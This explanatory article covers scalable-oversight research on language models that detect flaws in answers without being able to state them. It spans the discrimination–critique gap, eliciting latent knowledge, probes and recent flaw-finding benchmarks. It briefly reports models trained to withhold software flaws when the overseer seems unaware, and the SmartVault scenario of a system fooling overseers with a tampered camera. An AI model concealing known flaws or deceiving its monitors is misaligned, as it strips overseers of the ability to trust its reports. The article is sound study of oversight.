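# Acting on a model's judgment that an answer is flawed when it gives no critique

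## How a model can detect a flaw without explaining it

An unexplained flaw judgment is a label or score from a language model that marks an answer as flawed but does not identify the flaw. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems doing work that people cannot easily check.

Developers train language models by having people grade their answers and making the highly graded kind more likely. This works as long as the graders notice what is wrong, but on hard tasks they often don't. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of spotting every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on such grades can learn to produce answers that look good but contain the errors graders miss. Researchers have therefore tried giving graders a second model as an assistant. The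 assistant is most useful when it states the flaw, because the grader can then check it, but sometimes it can reliably produce only a numerical score.

An Alignment Forum post about OpenAI's work, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, by someone who had earlier worked with the team, includes an example of a flawed answer. The question is what happened to Yafa, a character in a story, in the winter of 1990. The answer given is that Israeli soldiers came to take her mother, but in the story they took her father.

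The policy is the model that writes the answers and that people want to train or oversee. In this case, a human contractor stood in for it and deliberately wrote the wrong answer. A discriminator is a model that takes the question and the answer and outputs only a probability that the answer is flawed, such as 0.9. A critique is a statement in ordinary language that names a specific flaw. Here the model did write one, which pointed out that it was the father. Ground truth is the correct verdict on the answer, known independently of the model under oversight. Anyone who reads the story can get it, but someone who has only the 0.9 and lacks the time or ability to read the story cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

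### One model, several jobs

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, made the first careful attempt to measure how far a model's ability to detect flaws exceeds its ability to state them. Working at OpenAI, they used five pre-trained models in the style of GPT-3. Their main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes what a passage says about one topic. Their contractors (labelers) wrote more than 6,000 such questions, with summaries, on more than 2,000 short stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles.

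Each model learned several jobs at once by imitating the labelers:

- Given a question, write an answer.
- Given a question and an answer, output "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer has flaws. Saunders and colleagues call this property critiqueability.
- Given a question and an answer, write a critique.
- Given all of that and a critique, output "Yes" or "No" to whether the critique is valid and helpful.

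The model was also trained to rewrite answers, with or without a critique. Because the discriminator and the critic are the same jointly trained network, any lead the discriminator has must come from the difference between the two tasks rather than from greater size or better training.

For the yes-or-no task, the researchers counted a summary as flawed if the labeler had written a critique of it, and didn't ask labelers separately whether it was flawed. Labelers had to write a critique whenever they rated a summary below 7 out of 7. The discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would find something to object to, which is close to, but not the same as, predicting whether the answer is wrong.

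To get a graded score instead of a bare label, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible words:

$$\text{critiqueability score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

If the model puts 0.60 on "Yes" and 0.15 on "No", with the rest spread over irrelevant words, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

In one randomly chosen sample from the study's appendix, a model summarized why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, called for a more limited view of human rights. The summary got a score of 0.510. The researchers then drew eight critiques from the model and removed the duplicates, and all five that remained concerned the spelling of "principals". The score alone doesn't show whether the flaw was the spelling or something wrong with the account of Pompeo's views that none of the critiques mentioned.

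### Measuring the gap

A percentage of correct verdicts can't be compared directly with a set of written critiques. Saunders and colleagues solved this by using each to choose between answers and measuring how good the chosen answers were. They used best-of-N, which means drawing N answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures flaws. They define three quantities.

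G is the average quality of an answer sampled from the policy without selection. D is the average quality of the answer a discriminator picks in best-of-N. C is the average quality of the answer picked in best-of-N using critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, and a human judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the problem is. The answer with the least severe problem is picked, and an invalid critique counts as no problem.

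The discrimination–critique gap is the amount by which D exceeds C. In their main results N is 2, and one round goes like this.

1. The policy writes two answers to the same question. Suppose that answer A is sound, and that answer B describes a cricket tournament but omits the winner, which the question called for.
2. For D, the discriminator scores both. It outputs 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so A survives.
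3. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer. It has to write one even for a perfect answer, so its critique of A names something that is not wrong, and the human rejects it. If its critique of B is that the winner is missing, the human accepts that, and A survives here too. But if its critique of B is some vague remark about clarity, the human rejects that as well. Both answers now look equally harmless, and the choice between them is a toss-up.
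4. Humans grade whichever answer survived. Averages over many questions give D and C.

A positive gap builds up from rounds in which the score pointed at B and the critique of B missed.

There are two reasons to use best-of-N rather than count the discriminator's correct verdicts. Larger models write flawed answers less often, so raw accuracy would mean something different for each model. A discriminator can also reach a respectable accuracy just by recognizing which questions are hard. Best-of-N prevents this because both answers respond to the same question.

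The researchers graded the surviving answers in several ways, and one of them, the win rate, has a ceiling that is easy to overlook. The win rate is how often humans prefer the survivor to an ordinary answer from the same policy, with ties counting half. With no selection it is 0.5. With perfect selection one might expect it to approach 1, but it cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2N). Saunders and colleagues state this bound without deriving it. The derivation is short. Take N answers, no two equally good, and a scorer that always finds the best one. Let the ordinary answer for comparison be one of the same N, picked at random. With probability 1/N it is the best answer itself, and the comparison is a tie, worth half a win. In every other case the best answer wins. So the win rate is

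$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

For N = 2 that is 75%, the figure the researchers themselves give. (Against a freshly drawn answer the ceiling would be N/(N+1), or two thirds, so their 75% presupposes a comparison within the draw.)

On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, the range of possible win rates is even narrower because many pairs are ties. If the policy is right half the time, a perfect choice between two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. The study's conversion formula, (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before)/2, turns this into a win rate of 62.5%. A useless discriminator would have a win rate of 50%, so a difference of a few points can be a large share of the possible gain.

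### What the study found

The researchers measured the gap on summarization and on four artificial tasks, where a short program can supply the ground truth about both answers and critiques. Whether the gap was positive or negative depended on the task.

| Task | What a valid critique has to name | Discrimination–critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A shortcoming that a human accepts | Positive |
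| 3-SAT: find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the proposed values fail to satisfy | Positive |
| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and the right answer to it | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative (according to the appendix; the main list of results leaves it out) |

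On summarization, the only realistic task of the five, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, but their discriminators also improved and stayed ahead. On most of the artificial tasks the gap may have shrunk with model size, while on RACE it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues conclude that gaps are specific to tasks and that it is unclear whether anyone can close them in general.

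Taking only one critique per answer does not seem to fully explain the positive gap on summarization. The researchers drew eight critiques per answer and showed the human the one the model rated most helpful, which worked better than a single critique. Showing the human all eight worked better still, but neither method seemed to catch up with the discriminator. So at least for these models, drawing seven more critiques did not usually produce the missing explanation.

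### How the gap can come out negative

The gap can be negative even though pointing out a flaw would seem to require detecting it. For C, a human, or a program standing in for one, checks each critique against the truth before it counts. The model can therefore offer a critique it has little confidence in and let the checker judge it. D gets no such help, because the discriminator's score goes into the selection unchecked.

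RACE shows how much this can help. A model that only guesses might compare two answer sheets, one fully correct and one with a single mistake. Its critique names one of the two questions at random and proposes one of the three other options as the right answer. Such a critique is never valid on the correct sheet, but it is valid one time in six on the flawed sheet. When it is valid, the checker rejects the flawed sheet. Otherwise the choice is random. This gives the correct choice 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/2), or about 58%, of the time. A discriminator that also guesses is right 50% of the time.

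Saunders and colleagues suspect that this search against the truth explains all of their negative gaps, though they did not test it. The obvious test is to let the model's own helpfulness score, instead of a human, decide whether a critique counts. They did try this on summarization and got roughly the same result as with the human-checked version, but the data were noisy. They also expect the advantage to fade in very large models, which should easily predict how a human will judge a critique.

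In the positive result on summarization, C scored lower even though the flaw in the method helped it, so the true gap between detecting and stating flaws may be larger than the measured one. However, there was no program to supply ground truth for summaries, so labelers supplied it, and the discriminator had learned from the same kind of labelers. Some of its lead might therefore come from predicting labelers' habits, for instance by recognizing a careless contractor's writing style, rather than from detecting flaws. Labelers also miss many flaws, as another experiment in the same study shows.

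### How much critiques help

In that experiment, labelers received a summary of a fairly long passage and wrote down every flaw they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. On model-written summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize in 54% of cases and assisted labelers in 78%, so the unassisted labels cannot be ground truth.

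Assisted labelers may have produced more critiques only because they accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers used summaries that a labeler had deliberately written to mislead, like the one about Yafa. The writer of each summary knew the planted flaw and could say whether others had found it. Unassisted labelers found it 27% of the time and assisted labelers 45% (both ±5 points). The writers also judged the other critiques, accepting 73% of those from unassisted labelers and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest.

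These gains are useful but modest, since labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* describes the work as probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic domain, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach works in practice.

Later experiments with other kinds of help have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a version of GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In one study, participants could question the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the other, participants researched the answers online, half of them with guidance from the model on how to do so. Neither the arguments nor the guidance helped overall,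 although the arguments did help when the model was wrong. In the online study, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong answers. The difference from the summaries seems to be that a labeler who reads that it was Yafa's father can check the story, while a layperson who reads an argument about specialist knowledge mostly has to decide whether to believe it.

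### Newer models

The gap results come from 2022 models that were trained only to imitate labelers, without reinforcement learning, and that did not reason at length before answering. The sizes and signs of those gaps may not hold for current systems, but later work suggests that detecting a flaw and stating it are still separate abilities.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, with expert notes on what was wrong in the flawed ones. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was clearly worse at naming the error. The best model on that set named the right error in 69% of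 the flawed solutions. The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. These scores can't be used to calculate the discrimination–critique gap as defined in 2022, because the study measures detection and naming on different scales and involves no selection between answers.

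More recent models look better on this point, at least for one kind of problem. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 designs of machine learning experiments from published papers and planted a methodological flaw in a copy of each. A model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the sounder design both times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of the pairs. The researchers then looked at pairs where a model had been right in only one order, which might suggest a lucky guess. They gave another model a description of the planted flaw and had it check whether the reasoning behind the correct choice included that flaw. For the more capable models, it did in over 86% of these cases.

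When a strong current model picks the better design, it can usually say why. But the format makes this easy, because the median planted flaw changes 2% of the text and the model can compare both versions to see which passage differs. An overseer with a single answer and a score has no untampered copy for comparison.

Experiments also show that a model can act on an error its text never mentions. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of models that work through a problem step by step. The models often still reached the correct final answer without writing anything to indicate that they had found an error. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activity associated with this unstated correction, and they could control how well the models detected errors by strengthening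 or weakening it. Correcting an error while reasoning is different, though, from judging someone else's finished answer.

Saunders and colleagues wanted to close the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them by improving critiques. They admit that the gap might stay large even after much effort, because a model may be unable to put some problems into words. In an appendix they label highly speculative, they also raise the possibility of using the discriminator itself as the training signal, if some ground truth is available and the discriminator looks excellent, generalizes well and outperforms the critiques.

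## What an unexplained flaw judgment is evidence of

Whether a discriminator's score should be used as a training signal depends on what produces it, and the score alone shows little about that. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does everything himself ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question asks for the story's setting. The answer is a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. If an overseer had only a score of 0.9 and no critique, they could not tell whether the score reflected that omission or something else.

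### Five explanations for one score

The most convenient explanation is that the model has detected the mismatch between "medieval kingdom" and "Minecraft" and would identify it in response to a better question. A general request for a critique might produce a remark about wording, while the question "What kind of world does this take place in?" might reveal the flaw at once.

The score might also rest on many weak signs, none of which amounts to an objection. For example, the answer spends two of its three sentences on the characters and is vague about the kingdom. Suppose ten such signs are independent and each is 1.5 times as common in flawed answers as in sound ones. Starting from even odds, they raise the odds of a flaw to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Real signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a score can be well founded without resting on an argument.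 Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people do at a glance, though they would struggle to explain why a certain photo of a cat does not show a dog.

A third possibility is a cue that has nothing to do with any flaw in this answer, such as the careless labeler's writing style. Such a cue can be hard to distinguish from the weak signs, because a careless labeler's style does go with flaws in the training data, and a score based on it will be right more often than chance. But the score would stay high if that labeler wrote a perfect summary, and it would drop if a careful colleague reworded a flawed one without fixing it. Saunders and colleagues note that such cues do not arise in their artificial tasks, which is one reason they expect the discrimination–critique gap to be harder to close on realistic ones.

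The model may also be withholding a flaw it can name. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) trained models to withhold the software flaws they find, but only when the overseer seems not to know the answer.

Finally, the answer may be fine and the score a false alarm. A false alarm is an outcome rather than a cause, since both weak signs and irrelevant cues can produce one.

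### Tests that separate the explanations

An overseer can't tell these apart from the 0.9 alone, but can change the answer and see whether the score changes. The predictions below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| What lies behind the score | Same content in another style | Suspected flaw repaired | Pointed questions about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw the model could name | Score stays high | Score falls | The model names the flaw |
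| Many weak signs | Score drifts down | Score barely moves | Vague critiques that vary between attempts |
| An unrelated cue | Score falls if the rewrite removes the cue | Score stays high | Critiques that do not hold up |
| A flaw the model withholds | Score stays high | Score falls, if the overseer finds the flaw unaided | Silence, or some lesser flaw |
| A false alarm | Depends on the cause | There is nothing to repair | Critiques that do not hold up |

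The flaw in the Minecraft example is easy to fix, and the study's corrected answer just adds that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. If that addition lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.2, the omission probably caused the high score. The overseer would also need a control, such as adding a harmless phrase of the same length elsewhere in the answer, to check whether lengthening the answer lowers the score by itself.

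Usually, though, the overseer doesn't suspect a particular flaw. The overseer can then rewrite one passage at a time and look for a rewrite that makes the score drop sharply. This method misses omissions, since no passage contains them. That is a serious limitation for summaries. Most of the critiques the model wrote for Saunders and colleagues' labelers concerned missing information.

To estimate the false alarm rate, the overseer has to mix in answers known to be sound and count how many the discriminator marks as flawed. This gives a rate for answers of that kind, but doesn't show whether any particular judgment is correct. Answers with planted flaws can show how many flaws a discriminator catches, but they are a poor test of whether a model withholds what it knows. A model that withholds only what the overseer doesn't know would pass if it could tell that the overseer had planted the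 flaws.

### "Cannot say" and "does not say"

An overseer may get a score without a critique because the model relied on weak signs or because it withheld a flaw, and the remedies differ. If the model has an explanation but hasn't been prompted to write it, better questions may be enough. If it has reason to hide the explanation, the overseer has to change the model's training or find the information in its internal activity. If there is no explanation in terms that people use, pressing the model for one only pushes it to make one up.

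The last two cases bring in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out when people cannot check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system works like this:

1. A trained predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera would show.
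2. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good, and carries them out.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the tampering isn't visible in the video.

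The obvious remedy is to give the predictor a reporter, an additional output that draws on the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the right answer and hope that its answers remain honest in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues object that two different reporters would pass this training equally well. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every position in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "out of the country". The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give identical answers on the simple cases and differ only when a person would be fooled. If the training labels contain human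 mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

A discriminator trained on labelers' verdicts raises the same question. It may have learned to detect flaws, or to predict when a labeler would object. The 2022 labels somewhat favored the latter, since labelers working alone missed most of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No label mentions it, so a discriminator trained on labels will not learn to mark code that contains it. They suggest that a critique model might do better here, because it only has to produce a claim that a person would confirm on seeing it.

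The SmartVault example also shows that an explanation isn't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues remark that if the reporter answers "no", the evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. A bare verdict would therefore be very valuable if it came from a direct translator, whereas a human simulator would only give the overseer the verdict people would have reached anyway. Another test is to check how often a discriminator marks answers as flawed that careful labelers, given plenty of time, then pass. A discriminator that merely predicts objections should rarely do this. One that often does is either detecting flaws the labelers miss or raising false alarms, and only ground truth can show which.

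When the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, announced its researchers' report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Where no such mapping is available, the model literally cannot say what the flaw is. It may represent the flaw in a form that matches no human concept, and then even an honest model could give only the score.

### Recognizing a defect only when asked

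Current models seem to leave much unsaid for a simpler reason. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models object to defective science questions. About 100 students contributed questions with natural errors, such as false premises, contradictory conditions or missing information. The test set has 1,000 of these questions, 125 from each of eight disciplines. Two annotators independently judged each one unsolvable as written.

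One question is to find the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on balanced data. GPT-4 put the numbers into the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that the three figures cannot all be true. It was right, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88% on balanced data.

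The researchers gave each model the same questions in three ways: as an ordinary request for an answer, with a hint that it should report any issue that prevents a valid answer, and as a direct question about whether there is such an issue. These are the percentages of defective questions where the model recognized the problem:

| Model | Ordinary request | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
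| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The researchers also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses where the model had recognized the problem only when asked. In about 35%, it had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it had answered only the part of the question that made sense. For example, when a question about enthalpy in metallurgy falsely assumed that quenching is the same as tempering, it explained enthalpy and ignored the false premise.

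These results fit the explanation that the model could name the flaw if asked well, and they don't look like concealment. An overseer who has only a score should therefore ask the model directly before concluding that no explanation exists. The last column doesn't measure accuracy, because every question in the test set is defective and a model that always answered "Yes, there is an issue" would score 100%. The models are also old, and judging a defective question is somewhat different from judging a flawed answer.

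### Invalid reasoning behind a correct answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, avoided the first of these problems by including sound solutions, and they tested much newer models. They asked whether models that reason at length can evaluate reasoning or just solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their dataset, VAIR (short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"), contains school and competition mathematics problems with solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers created the flaws by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a model write a circular argument. Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Any lower grade counted as a judgment that the solution was flawed.

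All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 marked down 25.2% of the solutions, GPT-5 marked down 51.6%, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%.

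In one case, the problem is to find the number of trucks among 60 vehicles if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer must be 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, though that equation appears nowhere in the solution. This reading is generous but not absurd, since the solution does state in words that 20 and its double make 60.

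Other failures also depend on what counts as a flaw. Every model did poorly on solutions with a deleted step. A lenient grader might consider these solutions brief rather than flawed, although the instructions explained that they should lose marks. The 195 people who took a version of the test were also close to chance on them. Overall, people marked down 74.5% of the faulty solutions and correctly solved 80.8% of the problems they were given to solve. Their problems came from the easier part of the material, so these results don't show that people are better at this than most models. But people graded only slightly worse than they solved, while several models graded far worse than they solved.

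In an experiment much like the tests described above, the researchers then took solutions that four open-weight models had wrongly passed and changed only the final number, from N to N + 1. The reasoning was as faulty as before, but the models reversed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. The altered solutions did deserve rejection, because their answers were now wrong, but the reversals show that the earlier verdicts depended heavily on the answer being right. A low flaw score can therefore depend on an irrelevant cue, just as a high one can. The result also raises a doubt about harder tasks. If a model detects flaws largely by working out the answer itself, it can't use that method on problems it cannot solve, which are the ones where an overseer most needs help.

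### One planted flaw in a research proposal

The *Tampered ML* benchmark tests judgments that have no final answer to check. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, counting only the pairs where it picked the sounder design in both presentation orders. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, were right in 86–88% of individual presentations, so part of their shortfall comes from changing their choice when the order changed. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual presentations and in both orders for 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was often the one with the sounder design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

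The models' reasoning shows that they tended to prefer the tampered design when it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. In one case, the model noticed that the tampered design let information leak into the training data, but judged this preferable to an unspecified procedure because the proposal disclosed it. Models often identified the right issue but gave it too little weight. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the models that one design contained a flaw, and improved further when they also named the category of flaw. So a better question would have led the models to find some of the missed flaws too.

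Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each design separately, from 0 to 100, three times, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They counted a pair as correct if the sound design had the higher average, with ties counting half. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it saw both designs together. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a model got a pair right in one format was only weakly correlated with whether it got that pair right in the other (correlations between 0.17 and 0.26).

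Some of these figures underestimate the models' ability. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. Based on a check by people with graduate training in the field, they estimate that only 86% of the remaining pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. If that estimate is right, Opus 5's both-orders accuracy on the valid pairs could be anywhere from 74% to 91%, depending on how it did on the rest. The upper half of that range is more likely, because the doubtful pairs were concentrated among those that strong models missed. However, real proposals may have several interacting weaknesses, and the researchers regard their accuracies as optimistic estimates for real oversight.

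### Do internal activations reveal more?

If a model represents a flaw but its stated verdict doesn't reflect it, a probe might do better than the verdict. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) reports that a growing number of studies find information in a model's activations about the quality of its output that doesn't match its stated confidence. In the paper's own experiment, at Google DeepMind, Gemma 3 27B answered more than 7,000 trivia questions. It stated its confidence in each answer, then saw the answer again and said whether it was correct.

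The model's answers were right 75.5% of the time. When it judged them, it confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. It was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied. Its sensitivity, where 0 is chance, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from the researchers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. An overseer who has a policy judge its own work should expect the lowest of these sensitivities.

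A probe reading the activations just after the answer predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.908 for the best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does. But the probe predicted whether the model would call the answer correct, not whether it was correct. Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would accept them too.

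Their better evidence for unexpressed knowledge comes from repair attempts. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. In a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.774 and the outward signals 0.568. So the activations contain some information about whether a repair will succeed that the outputs don't, though not much in Gemma's case.

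Other results give less support to the idea that models hold correct verdicts they don't express. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in the same Gemma model just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for a calibrated confidence score. The low figure may be partly because there was not yet a finished answer to evaluate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence better predicts whether a model will later stand by its answer or abstain than whether the answer is right.

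Sun and colleagues also trained probes to test whether their models had internally registered the faulty reasoning they accepted. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe separated sound from faulty solutions with about 89% accuracy when the model's own verdict was correct. Its accuracy fell below 50% on faulty solutions that had fooled the model, and including such cases in its training didn't help. Simple probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, this probe usually repeated the model's mistake in the cases where an overseer would most want a check on the verdict.

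### What accuracy an overseer may assume

No single figure from these studies applies to a new task, but in several of them models missed flaws more often than they raised false alarms. This makes a "flawed" verdict more informative than a "sound" one. Combining Gemma's rates shows that about 84% of the answers it rejected as flawed, all of them its own, were wrong. About 18% of the answers it confirmed were also wrong, compared with 24.5% before any check, so confirmation reduced the risk of error by only about a quarter.

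Even the 84% depends on how common flaws are. A discriminator that correctly marks 80% of flawed answers as flawed, and wrongly marks 10% of sound ones, would be close to the better results on VAIR. Its flaw judgments would be correct 89% of the time if half of all answers were flawed, but only 30% of the time if one in twenty were.

The 68.8% from *Tampered ML* is the most relevant figure for subtle flaws in work with no final answer to check. It measures only how often the sound design scored higher than its tampered version, so it doesn't show that any particular cutoff would separate sound proposals from flawed ones. An overseer who wants to rely on a score of 0.9 has to measure how often answers with that score are flawed, using answers from the same policy to the same kind of question, and repeat the measurement whenever the policy changes.

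## Asking the model for the missing explanation

A flag is a flaw judgment that has crossed a set threshold and triggers some action. The cheapest action is to ask the model what is wrong with the answer. One request may fail even if the model could name the flaw, and in the 2022 experiments eight critiques worked better than one. So an overseer can use the flag to start a search:

1. Ask for many critiques of the flagged answer, each in a fresh attempt.
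2. Score each critique for validity, using the same model or another one.
3. Show the best critique to a human, who checks it against the answer.
4. If no critique holds up, record that, along with the flaw score and the number of attempts.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of naming the real flaw and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will name it 83% of the time. But more attempts also make it more likely that a bad critique of a sound answer will pass the validity check, so the check has to be stricter. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad critiques, at least one of eight critiques of a sound answer will pass 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 will pass 96% of the time.

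*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search of this kind, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to label mathematical proofs. The verifier is a model that reads a proof, lists any issues and scores it: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. It analyzes each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reports an issue, the model writes several assessments of whether the issue is real, and the majority decides. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a legitimate issue, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. Requiring several confirmed analyses instead of one protects against the false positives of a long search. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced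 human labeling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

The timing of the request also matters. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They reduced this tendency by rewarding honest self-evaluation. Under their reward, a model that submits a worthless proof and correctly says what is wrong with it gets 0.24 out of 1, while one that submits the same proof and calls it correct gets 0.

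### Correct verdicts with invented critiques

A model that has judged an answer to be flawed can nearly always write an objection when asked for one, even if it based its judgment on weak signs or an irrelevant cue rather than a specific flaw. In that case, if the answer does have a flaw, the verdict is correct but the critique is invented, and an overseer who checks only verdicts won't notice.

Recchia and colleagues point out that research on oversight has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether a judge who rejects an answer has found the real error. They built the *FindTheFlaws* datasets to test this:

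- **Adversarial MedQA** has a GPT-4 model's answers to medical exam questions, most of them questions it got wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. The researchers consider 222 of the 319 questions reliable.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 hard science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. Experts, most with PhDs, revised the flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with internet access.
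- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 problems, mainly from mathematics, science and finance. GPT-4 planted an error in each expert solution, and the researchers checked where it was.
- **Python650** has correct and buggy programs, with arguments for and against each one. Two programmers noted what was wrong with the arguments.
- **CELS** has arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence.

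A version of Claude decided whether the error that a model named was the one the expert had described. These are the percentages for the earlier set of models on GPQA Diamond Plus:

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where the model named the expert's error | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 31.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 41.0 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8 | 53.4 | 62.3 |
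| o3-mini | 95.8 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 65.4 | 41.9 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini each rejected at least 34% of the flawed solutions without naming the error the expert had identified, although o3-mini looks far better on verdicts alone. The last column helps explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught nearly all the flawed solutions but also rejected most of the sound ones. A model that rejects almost everything will be right about the flawed solutions whether or not it has found an error, and its objections to sound solutions will be either invented or trivial.

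Some of the mismatches, however, arise because people can disagree about which error comes first, not because the model invented an error. When the researchers gave o3-mini the labeled correct and flawed solutions side by side, it still agreed with the solutions' authors about the first error only 73.8% of the time. Agreement was lower in medicine, where a single clinician named the same problem as the reference clinician in 34.4% of the flawed answers.

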